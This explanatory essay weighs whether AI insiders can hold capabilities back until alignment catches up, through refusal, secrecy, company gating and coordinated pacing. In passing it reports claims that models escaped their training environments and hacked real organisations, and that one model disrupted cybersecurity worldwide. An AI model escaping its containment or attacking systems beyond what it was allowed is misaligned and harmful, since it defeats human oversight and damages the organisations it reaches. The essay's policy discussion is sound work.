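# Whether the people who understand both AI capabilities and alignment can hold capabilities back until alignment catches up

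## What the question asks

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) do two kinds of research and engineering on the same systems. Capabilities work makes the systems able to do more. Alignment work makes them reliably do what their developers intend, and lets people verify that they do. A more capable system can cause more harm when it does something its developers did not intend, so many researchers want alignment to stay ahead. The few people who know both kinds of work first-hand are mostly employed at frontier companies, the developers whose best models are among the most capable in the world, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The question is whether these insiders can hold capabilities back until alignment catches up, and whether they will, through conscience, shared norms, company policy and agreements with rivals. Restraint that a group imposes on its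 own members without a legal duty is called self-policing.

### Capabilities work and alignment work

Anthropic runs a speed test on each of its new models that is a small example of capabilities work. Staff give the model, Claude, code that trains a small AI system and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay of June 2026, reports that the model of May 2025 made the code about three times faster and the model of April 2026 about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that real training runs do not speed up by the same factor. Faster training code lets a developer do more training with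 the same computing power, but it does not make the trained model's behaviour more dependable.

Alignment researchers expect that people will have to supervise systems that outperform them, and they can study this problem by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. They compare the strong model's score with a floor (the weak supervisor's own score) and a ceiling (the strong model's score after training on correct answers). If the floor is 60 points and the ceiling is 80, a strong model that scores 75 under weak supervision has recovered three quarters of the gap. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents that designed their own experiments recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem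 and written the scoring rules.

Some research counts as both capabilities and alignment work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. This improves alignment by making the model follow its users' intentions more closely, and it also makes the model more useful. The essay *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* names this technique as the most prominent case of alignment work that also improves capabilities.

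Claude did much of the work in both of Anthropic's examples. Taken to its end, that trend would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors, in the full form without human involvement. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable, though by then Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. With full recursive self-improvement, Anthropic expects the pace of progress to depend on computing power or on how fast AI systems find more efficient methods, while people mostly check the results. This matters for self-policing because researchers can slow a project by withholding their labour only while the project needs it.

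### What it means to stay behind

Capabilities stay behind alignment as long as nobody builds or uses a system more capable than its safeguards are known to handle. For example, the developer of a model that can break into computer networks might keep it in a sealed test environment, train it to refuse criminal requests and monitor what it does. Capabilities are still behind only if the developer has good evidence that these measures work on a model this capable. Evidence from weaker models alone is not enough, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Building and using a model need separate checks, since it can escape a test environment before any customer uses it.

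Capabilities and alignment have no common unit, so they can't be plotted on one chart to see when alignment catches up. Capabilities have some usable scales. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete on its own, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic cites a rise from about four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later. Alignment has no comparable scale. The 97% in the supervision experiment is a share of the gap on one problem, so it can't be compared with a task length. Even the capabilities scale has an upper limit. METR put one of Anthropic's 2026 models at "at least" sixteen hours and said that this was about as far as its tasks could measure.

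Alignment has caught up only when there is a working safeguard for every dangerous thing the system can do. If one is missing, capabilities are still ahead, however good the other safeguards are. Testers can overlook an ability, and a safeguard that passed its tests can fail in conditions nobody tried. Because the evidence is never complete, somebody has to judge whether it is good enough, and the people who call for restraint disagree about who that should be.

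*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) asked frontier companies to work together, under a framework that third parties can verify, until progress on alignment and safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of capabilities. Read literally, this condition compares rates of progress, which makes it weaker than it looks. Alignment could improve faster than capabilities for years and still fall short of what existing models require. A 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, would instead rely on the judgment of scientists and the public. The letter, reproduced in the AI Safety Newsletter, calls for a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". Anthropic wrote that a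 credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but did not name an adjudicator.

Holding capabilities back can mean slowing their growth or pausing work on them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses "pacing" to mean slowing capabilities growth "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress would still seem fast. He estimates that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on alignment (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). A pause is stricter. In a unilateral pause, one developer stops or delays work regardless of what its rivals do, and in a coordinated pause, several do so under shared conditions.

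### Differential technological development

In a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the aim of getting protective technology first "differential technological development". He assumed that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development. Some people will violate any ban. That may be tolerable for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single violation of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. Bostrom argued that people can still influence how fast various technologies arrive and perhaps in which order. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology, that means promoting vaccines and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons.

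Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, goes through the passage almost line by line in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). He thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too easily, and compares them to house locks, which are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar. He also finds that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are protective. A missile shield, for example, defends a country but also lets it strike first with less fear of retaliation. Bostrom's 2002 paper put superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, on the grounds that it could help against other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would class it that way now. He concludes that independent judges from diverse backgrounds should regularly re-evaluate such classifications.

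Under this principle, AI developers should speed up alignment relative to capabilities. This is harder than in biology, where a vaccine and a weapon are at least different objects. In AI, the protective work and the dangerous work concern the same model, and often the same people do both. Nielsen also describes what he calls the stability problem, which is that even if one developer aligns its system, its enemies' systems may remain unaligned. So a company can hold its own capabilities back until its safeguards are ready while capabilities elsewhere get ahead of safeguards.

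### The insiders and what they can do

Bostrom remarked in passing that how much "we" can affect the order of technologies depends on how one defines "we". The proposal to rely on insiders defines it very narrowly. Fortune (2026) reported on a statement about slowing AI development, and its signatories give an idea of the group. They include Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and more than a thousand other employees of leading AI companies. Not everyone on such a list has working knowledge of both capabilities and alignment, and some people who have it work elsewhere.

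People look to insiders partly because they see trouble first. Public tests reveal a good deal about what released models can do, but Anthropic argues that measuring how much AI is speeding up AI development takes direct evidence from inside the companies. The companies also still depend on insiders' work. Claude may write most of Anthropic's code, but the company says the model still lags well behind people in judging which goals to pursue. Bores and colleagues argued instead that the companies have the technical expertise and the moral responsibility to act, and that AI is likely to advance faster than governments currently move. Insiders are not neutral, however. The Indian Express noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his appeal, and a company in that position has a financial stake in how fast it moves.

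Insiders can hold back in four ways, which call for more and more coordination:

1. A researcher can decline to do the work. This takes no one else's consent, and it removes one person's labour from a project that others may continue.
2. Researchers can do the work and withhold the results, by not publishing a method or by keeping its details within a small group. Everyone who knows the secret has to keep it, and Bostrom warned that once many people share one, stopping its further spread becomes extremely hard.
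3. A company can gate its own training or release, which means that it refuses to go past a certain point until specified safeguards are in place. Companies usually set out such conditions in a safety framework, a published policy that matches safeguards to levels of capability. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes Anthropic's policy as one of this type.
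4. Companies can agree with one another to slow down or stop. Anthropic thinks that a meaningful agreement would have to include several well-resourced developers in several countries, all stopping under the same conditions and each able to verify that the others have stopped.

It matters whether a company holds back a model's deployment or its training. According to Outlook India, Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, suggested that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from public deployment. This protects the public from misuse of the model, but the company still has a system that may already exceed its safeguards, and can use it to build the next one. Holding back training avoids this, but the company gives up more. Anthropic said that a company could begin a unilateral pause immediately, but that the main effect would be to change who is in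 front.

### Three positions

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the danger from AI depends on choices, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Most of the argument is about whether developers will do this voluntarily or have to be required to.

Some people think insiders can keep capabilities from outpacing alignment on their own, because they understand the systems best and can act before a legislature does. Others think only binding rules can do this, because, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts it, no single lab can risk slowing down alone. Opponents of both views think nobody should hold capabilities back, because delay postpones the benefits of AI and may let a rival take the lead. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered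 the Hardest Test* reports that US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

Many of the people involved combine the first two views. Bores and colleagues asked the companies for a voluntary agreement but said this was no replacement for government action. Amodei wants companies to set common standards alongside legislation, since laws take time. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, the US congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) argued that the country needs mandatory rules because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations. He gave that as his reason for supporting the employees' statement.

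The question became a practical one in 2026. AI systems had taken on enough of the work of building AI to shorten the time available for safeguards, and staff at rival companies began to ask publicly for the means to slow down if it became necessary. In their joint statement, which Fortune reported and *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces, they wrote that the world does not yet have those means. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed that the statement called for neither a stop nor a pause.

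## The case that insiders can hold capabilities back themselves

Some researchers think insiders already have part of what the employees' statement asked for, because they can withhold the labour and ideas that frontier companies need.

People who take this view disagree about what insiders should do. Some ask individual researchers to refuse capabilities work and keep dangerous results private. Others, including Amodei, want company leaders to keep their companies near the frontier of AI capabilities, build carefully and encourage rivals to adopt safer practices.

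### Refusing the work

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment, made the plainest appeal to individuals. In *Request*, a post of May 2023, he asked everyone pushing the frontier of AI capabilities to stop, and called the work "highly anti-social". Soares expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at least as capable as humans across most intellectual work) to kill everyone at once if people build it before they understand what they are doing. He asked only for a temporary stop, and wrote that building AGI eventually is imperative.

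The request covers only people who directly and deliberately advance capabilities. Soares exempted alignment researchers whose work sometimes advances capabilities as a side effect, though he said he would make some of their trade-offs differently. One commenter gave the example of ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. The makers of AutoGPT, a program that lets a model carry out long tasks on its own, had read OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 and may have been inspired by ARC Evals. The commenter guessed that this had sped up AI progress by a few weeks at most, and thought the tests were worth it.

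Another commenter objected that anyone who reads the request will decide that the exemption covers their own work. Soares conceded that some people who want to do capabilities research will find a way to call it alignment. But he thought that plenty of others do capabilities research openly, and that the request was worth making to them.

Soares suggested that these people could instead work out why modern AI systems perform as well as they do. He wanted them to form a network across organisations and promise not to use their insights to push the frontier until they understood what they were doing. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, another 2023 post, he added that members should share their findings freely within the network. Researchers who keep an idea private lose their colleagues' help and criticism, and a trusted network would restore some of both. Soares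 did not propose a way to vet members or punish a breach, so the pledge would depend on their honesty.

Refusal also changes who is left doing the work. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, an October 2023 post, calls it "individual withdrawal" and argues that nearly all forms of it are counterproductive. If everyone who worries about AI leaves the leading companies, the remaining staff will be less worried about it. Those companies will then hire fewer alignment researchers, and alignment researchers elsewhere will have less computing power and less access to the newest models. Warnings about AI will also carry less weight. The post's example is the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk, whose first signatures came from prominent AI scientists and company leaders rather than from MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the post's account, the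 public listens to these scientists and leaders because they built the technology.

One critic of withdrawal guessed that if a fifth of capabilities researchers left, the time until AGI would grow by only 5 to 10%, because each extra researcher adds less than the one before and growth in computing power drives about half of progress. If AGI were ten years away, that would be a delay of six to twelve months. Given the value Amodei puts on an extra year or two, a delay of this size may be worth having. The critic still thought withdrawal wasn't worth it, because the people who stayed would be those least inclined to use the extra time well.

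In a reply to the October post, one researcher accepted that these costs are real and argued that people should weigh them case by case. Someone who joins OpenAI to promote safety should keep asking what they are actually working on, whether they are arguing for the things they came to argue for, and whether social pressure is changing their views in ways they do not endorse.

### A high bar for capabilities work

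Conjecture, a company that works on alignment, would allow some capabilities work, but only if the case for it is "overwhelming". It argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance that unaligned AGI leads to catastrophe should treat speeding up AGI much as most people treat stealing, which may occasionally be necessary but needs more than a plausible excuse.

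Conjecture gave two reasons for setting the bar so high. Capabilities work brings far more money and prestige than alignment work, so people will find arguments for it faster than arguments against it. Also, any group can go ahead without asking the others, so the decision falls to whichever group is most optimistic. If ten groups independently judge the same dangerous project, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%.

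Conjecture argued that few researchers work at the cutting edge, so a useful idea can go unnoticed for a long time. It was replying to a common defence of capabilities work, that somebody else would soon do it anyway. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had argued this about reinforcement learning from human feedback. He thought the technique was not yet very important commercially, and that others were increasingly certain to develop it as it became more important. As an example of an idea that went unnoticed, Conjecture cited chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by having the model reason step by step. For a few years hardly anyone outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew about it. Once it became public, companies began training their models to reason this way, and capabilities rose significantly.

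Conjecture also argued that small early steps do more harm than they seem to, because progress compounds. Suppose capabilities double every year and a discovery adds one unit. If capabilities stand at 10 units, the discovery raises them by 10% and brings every later milestone forward by about seven weeks. At 100 units, it raises them by 1% and brings later milestones forward by about five days. But if somebody else would have made the discovery a month later, most of the head start disappears after that month. So Christiano and Conjecture disagree largely about how long others would have taken, and the example of chain-of-thought prompting suggests that it can be years.

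### Keeping results private

A researcher who does not want to give up the work can keep its results from spreading. In November 2018 MIRI announced, in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, that it would make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". It would release results only if someone explicitly decided to, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. In most of science, researchers share results by default and need a reason to withhold them.

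Conjecture published its internal rules on secrecy in full. They cover "infohazards", by which the company means information that could speed up AGI if it spread. Code that trains AI systems faster is one example. Even the news that Conjecture is interested in a published technique for faster training counts, since it would draw attention to the technique. Staff mark every project as secret, private or public:

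- Only people on a written list may know about a secret project.
- Staff may discuss a private project with named groups, such as the staff of another alignment organisation.
- Anyone may know about a public project.

Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. Publishing a private result requires agreement from every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. The company dismisses anyone who leaks on purpose, including its leaders.

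Conjecture limits who knows each secret because the risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who know it. If each person independently keeps a secret with probability *p*, thirty people all keep it with probability *p*³⁰. That is 74% when each person is 99% reliable, 21% at 95%, and 4% at 90%. A frontier company has many more than thirty employees, so under this model, secrecy works only for small teams. Between organisations, Conjecture relied mostly on the damage a leak would do to the leaker's reputation, which it thought was enough while the alignment field remained small.

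Secrecy has drawbacks for the people who practise it. Thomas Kwa, who worked on a MIRI research team from September 2022 to September 2023, described them in a dialogue, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). The team believed that Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was useful for both capabilities and alignment, and that if it discussed its work with other alignment researchers, this way of thinking might spread among them, reach OpenAI and speed up capabilities there. Kwa later decided that the team had been "overly cautious". He said it did not have enough evidence for this chain of events and should have shared more.

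The rules were also hard to apply. Members needed Soares's approval to share ideas he had given them outside the team, but could share their own as they saw fit. Because the project's purpose was to learn to think like Soares, members would have needed a long conversation to establish which ideas came from whom, and this discouraged them from sharing anything. Soares also kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because they were close to capabilities insights. When the team did discuss its work with an outside researcher, the researcher pointed out enough problems that Kwa said he would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier.

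Kwa's account covers one small team, and he also blamed its lack of experience and the shortage of concrete problems to work on. He thought full access to Soares's ideas would have made success more likely, but he was not sure the project would have succeeded. Outsiders can't settle the matter because they don't know what MIRI has kept secret.

Kwa thought a team could work in the open until it began to produce impressive results and then go private, since a breakthrough is unlikely to come all at once. Soares had proposed similar timing for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But if researchers ever understood models well enough to make a real difference to safety, he expected them to find serious capabilities improvements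 first. They would therefore have to make their work private before they found those improvements. He thought it much more important that people doing direct capabilities research stop publishing, and admitted that he had no good solution to the trade-off.

One commenter replied that Soares was picturing interpretability as a search for a few big insights, which a small group can keep to itself. If interpretability is mainly about building good tools, it needs thousands of users to find faults and make small improvements. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, five years on, everybody could easily look inside their models and did so. Another reply raised the selection problem again, arguing that researchers who see no danger would keep publishing and so might end up building the most advanced systems.

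*Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (Leake, 2024) took the argument for secrecy furthest. Tamsin Leake argued that almost any idea about AI may be dangerous to spread, because far more people, with far more money, are trying to build superintelligence of any kind than are trying to build an aligned one. A published idea therefore reaches more people who will use it for capabilities than for alignment. Leake wanted researchers to share their ideas only in private with trusted colleagues. In the discussion that followed, Leake exempted most work on what goals an AI should have, as opposed to how to give it those goals, and explained that the post was meant for people who publish without weighing the effects.

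Several alignment researchers answered that ideas are easy to come up with, and that capabilities researchers ignore most of them until an experiment shows that they work. One critic supposed that ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety, that all are equally able, and that safety researchers would make half as much progress if they stopped publishing. Even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities work would grow by only a tenth. On these assumptions, secrecy makes sense only if safety papers help capabilities more than deliberate capabilities work does. Leake's supporters think some safety papers have done this, and their usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

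### A rule for deciding what to publish

A researcher who wants a policy between MIRI's default and full openness has to judge each result separately. Anthropic describes doing this in a statement quoted in an online thread that begins *What organizations other than Conjecture have*. The company does not regard any area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and has a formal review for difficult cases.

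The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called for guidelines for such decisions in *Needed: AI infohazard policy*, a post that LessWrong's *Information hazards* index dates to September 2020. A commenter proposed a rule based on a simple model in which research adds to two quantities, capabilities and alignment. When capabilities reach some level *C*, an unaligned system becomes catastrophic. When alignment reaches some level *A*, developers know how to prevent this. The outcome is good if alignment reaches *A* before capabilities reach *C*.

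Suppose the outcome is good if alignment reaches a threshold *A* by the time capabilities reach a threshold *C*. If research adds *r* units of alignment for each unit of capabilities, alignment will be at *r* × *C* when capabilities reach *C*, so the outcome is good if *r* is at least *A*/*C*. Nobody knows *A* or *C*, but a higher *r* always improves the odds. So a researcher should publish a result only if its ratio of alignment to capabilities is higher than the ratio for research as a whole. A result with the average ratio brings both thresholds closer without changing which is reached first.

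The answer depends on what counts as research as a whole. A reply in the discussion imagined a researcher whose results usually have a much better ratio than the rest of the world's, but who one year gets a result that is only slightly better. Made-up numbers show why publishing it can be a mistake:

| | Alignment | Capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the world | 2 | 100 | 1:50 |
| The researcher's other results | 10 | 20 | 1:2 |
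| Total without the new result | 12 | 120 | 1:10 |
| The new result | 1 | 40 | 1:40 |
| Total with the new result | 13 | 160 | about 1:12 |

The new result has a better ratio than the rest of the world's 1:50, so a researcher who compares it only with other people's work will publish it. But publishing it lowers the total ratio from 1:10 to about 1:12. Suppose that *A* is 90, *C* is 1,000, and the total ratio stays the same from now on. When capabilities reach 1,000, alignment will be at 100 if the ratio is 1:10, but only about 81 at the lower ratio, which is less than the 90 needed. The researcher should therefore include their own other work in the comparison and keep this result private.

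For a researcher who contributes very little, the same result can be worth publishing. If the researcher's other results add only 0.1 to alignment and 0.2 to capabilities, the total ratio is about 1:48 without the new result, and publishing it raises the ratio to about 1:45. The rule is strictest for people who contribute a lot of good alignment work, because publishing such a result would dilute their contribution the most.

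The reply added that luck makes the rule stricter. Progress is uneven, and a few good years for alignment could change the outcome. If the average trend is towards failure, a result with the average ratio is harmful, because it moves the world further along that trend and leaves less time for a lucky break. Another participant pointed out that a high ratio is not always enough. An alignment method might solve much of the problem and add nothing to capabilities, but if large companies wrongly believe that it solves the whole problem, they may go ahead when they would otherwise have waited.

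Capabilities and alignment have no common unit, so nobody can fill in the table. The rule is still useful because researchers who follow it compare a result's effect on alignment with its effect on capabilities, rather than publishing merely because the result helps alignment. A reply to the October 2023 post described an easier case, in which a researcher has an idea that anyone building AGI is bound to discover if it is correct. The researcher can keep it private, continue developing the safety work that depends on it, and speak freely once somebody else publishes the idea.

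### The race to the top

A company can hold back on a scale that no individual can. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, describes two ways for one developer to do so in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. In "burning a lead", a company that is ahead slows down and spends the extra time on safety without falling behind. In "dropping out of the race", it slows or stops even though rivals will overtake it. Carlsmith thinks restraint by one company carries less risk of concentrating power than collective restraint does.

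Neither burning a lead nor dropping out does much about the other developers. A company that is six months ahead can gain at most six months by burning its lead. Carlsmith notes that the lead may be small if everyone is racing, even if they are racing to gain a lead they can burn later. A company that drops out can put more of its resources into safety research that everyone can use, but the remaining companies are still dangerous.

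Amodei has a plan, which he calls the race to the top, for spreading one company's good practices to the others. A company works at the frontier, develops strong safeguards and publishes its safety techniques, which rivals can then adopt. Its reputation attracts talented people, and rivals copy its practices to compete for them. It also publishes detailed analyses of risk, which help the public oversee the whole industry. Amodei stresses that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

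Amodei's most concrete example is recruiting. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and when they accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He says that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it results from many separate decisions without central direction, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason.

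This is Amodei's account of his company's strategy, and he gives no figures on how often rivals have changed their practices in response. The mechanism should work best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can copy without falling behind, such as publishing a safety test or improving a whistleblower policy. It should work less well for slowing down, since a company that copies a slowdown gives up some of its competitive position.

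The plan also depends on being near the front. Amodei concedes "a real tension", because a leading company can do more to raise the others' standards but also speeds up the whole field. He says the plan still works to some extent for a company in second place. He believes Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy despite many mistakes, and says the company has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He thinks stopping AI development altogether would be infeasible and undesirable, although he now wants the field to slow down.

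Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, answered that Anthropic is running two races. By competing to build superintelligence, it pushes its rivals to compete harder, and it also pushes them towards its own safety standards. He considers those standards "woefully inadequate", so rivals who adopt them are still unsafe and reach superintelligence sooner. He added that Anthropic has less reason to lead if its plan can work from second place, as Amodei admits it can.

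Mowshowitz likes the recruiting mechanism and thinks its effects are usually good, but he also thinks it could mislead Anthropic's rivals. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture and may praise a practice for that reason. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

Outsiders can see one company copying another in the case of embedded evaluators, who are external assessors working inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to using them and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz called both commitments excellent but said the companies had not yet given the evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

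### Why supporters of individual restraint often reject the race to the top

Anthropic can stay near the front only if skilled people there push the frontier, which is the work Soares asked people to stop. Mowshowitz has given individuals similar advice. In a passage quoted in the October 2023 post, he warned that people who go into AI to help usually end up working mainly on capabilities and making the situation worse. The two groups also disagree about publication. Amodei wants rivals to adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, but Leake expects a company like OpenAI to use any insight it receives to build dangerous systems faster.

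Some people reject individual restraint for the opposite reason. The October 2023 post says that the first AGI is likely to come from very cautious people who take the risk seriously, as long as they do not leave. Someone replied, agreeing that this would be much better than the alternative but noting that experts strongly disagree about whether caution would be enough.

Much of the disagreement is about that question. Amodei believes careful training, testing and safeguards can make the risks very small, in which case spreading the best company's practices makes everyone safer. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz says he does not explain why he thinks Anthropic would notice in time that it could no longer build AI safely. Soares thinks developers do not yet understand the systems they are building. If so, a company can follow the best practice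 available and still lose control of its system, and a faster race leaves less time to learn how to prevent this.

*Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* reviews the safety policies that companies supplied for a UK government summit. It judges none of them close to adequate, but some "importantly better than others". The differences suggest that companies with weaker policies could improve by copying the stronger ones, though by this assessment they would all still fall well short even if they matched the best.

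Few people on either side now expect self-policing to be enough. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". MIRI has moved further from its earlier reliance on private research. It said in its 2024 strategy update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, and that it wanted to make an agreement between major governments more likely.

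## The case that only binding rules can hold capabilities back

MIRI and Amodei disagree about whether anyone should be building frontier AI at all, yet both now look to governments. People who think only binding rules can work argue that even sincere insiders can't slow down enough by themselves, so their case doesn't depend on insiders being reckless or dishonest.

### Why wanting to slow down may not be enough

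Suppose the head of a frontier company delays a training run by six weeks so that her staff can finish their safeguards. Her rivals carry on, so only her company loses ground, and it may lose a lot. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, and that Amodei called this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

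She would be more willing to wait if her rivals promised to wait too. But companies train models on their own systems, where competitors can't watch. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, complained that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", and that it did not know whether other developers were following comparable standards. Even invited outsiders see only part of a company's work. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

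A promise to slow down also has to be specific enough to break. Ten days after Amodei called for pacing in September, Anthropic released a new model, and it released two more in November. Its head of product management for research told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." The releases may be consistent with that call, but without an agreed speed, neither rivals nor the public can tell whether a company is keeping its word.

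Each company has a reason to keep advancing capabilities even if it would prefer that everybody slowed down, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A binding rule is supposed to change this by giving someone the power to inspect every company and penalise those that don't comply. A company can then delay a training run knowing that its rivals must do the same.

The rule has to cover every developer for two reasons. A single company that refuses to slow down puts competitive pressure on all the others, and a single careless developer can do serious harm whatever the others do. Amodei made the second argument in November 2026. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, but argued that the public is in danger if even one company breaks its commitments.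 An agreement among the leading companies could relieve most of the competitive pressure as long as everyone else was well behind, but it would not restrain a reckless developer who had not signed.

A national law doesn't reach everyone either. Freedom Bunker points out that the law Amodei wants would bind only American companies, and that a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI was 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. Amodei thinks the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. He proposes to protect it by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres from China, and guarding model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to InfoCom, the reasoning is that a secure lead would give American companies room to develop their models more carefully.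 If the lead disappeared, a domestic law would leave them in the same position as a company that delays alone.

OpenAI's leaders extended the argument to an international rule in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, for AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. The agency would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The leaders also suggested that developers could agree, with the agency's backing, to limit annual growth in frontier capabilities. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily first, and individual countries could follow.

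### What the employees asked for

The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is the best evidence of how many insiders accept some of this argument. Its signatories wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They said that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

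The statement had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). A day later, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) put the number above 1,200. The statement's website listed 1,171 at one point. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, and Thinking Machines' chief scientist John Schulman. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

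People signed *Pacing the Frontier* for different reasons. In the personal comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" in which no actor is willing to stop unilaterally, which is close to the argument for binding rules. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks would not keep up with new models. Edward Hughes, chief scientist at Inherent, wanted time to understand how AI changes society as a whole. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, writing as a foreign national, thought American support was essential for everyone else's prosperity.

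Schulman signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. A view is common knowledge when many people hold it, each knows that the others hold it, and each knows that the others know this. An executive who wrongly believes that rivals would never slow down has no reason to propose a slowdown, and a public list of names can correct that belief. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved.

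The signatories therefore agree on the problem more than on the remedy. They jointly ask only for tools, which a signatory could want for a voluntary agreement, a law or a treaty. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan they wanted support from a third party if the time came to slow down. According to Nolan, experts expect that third party to be neutral and backed by government, so that it can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

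### Law or shared standards

By November, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders were proposing different remedies. They published them on the same day, the 30th.

Amodei had moved towards binding rules over several months. Anthropic had mostly supported laws requiring companies to disclose what they are doing, arguing that the risks were not yet clear enough for precise regulation. In June he wrote that disclosure was no longer enough and that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had disrupted cybersecurity around the world, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

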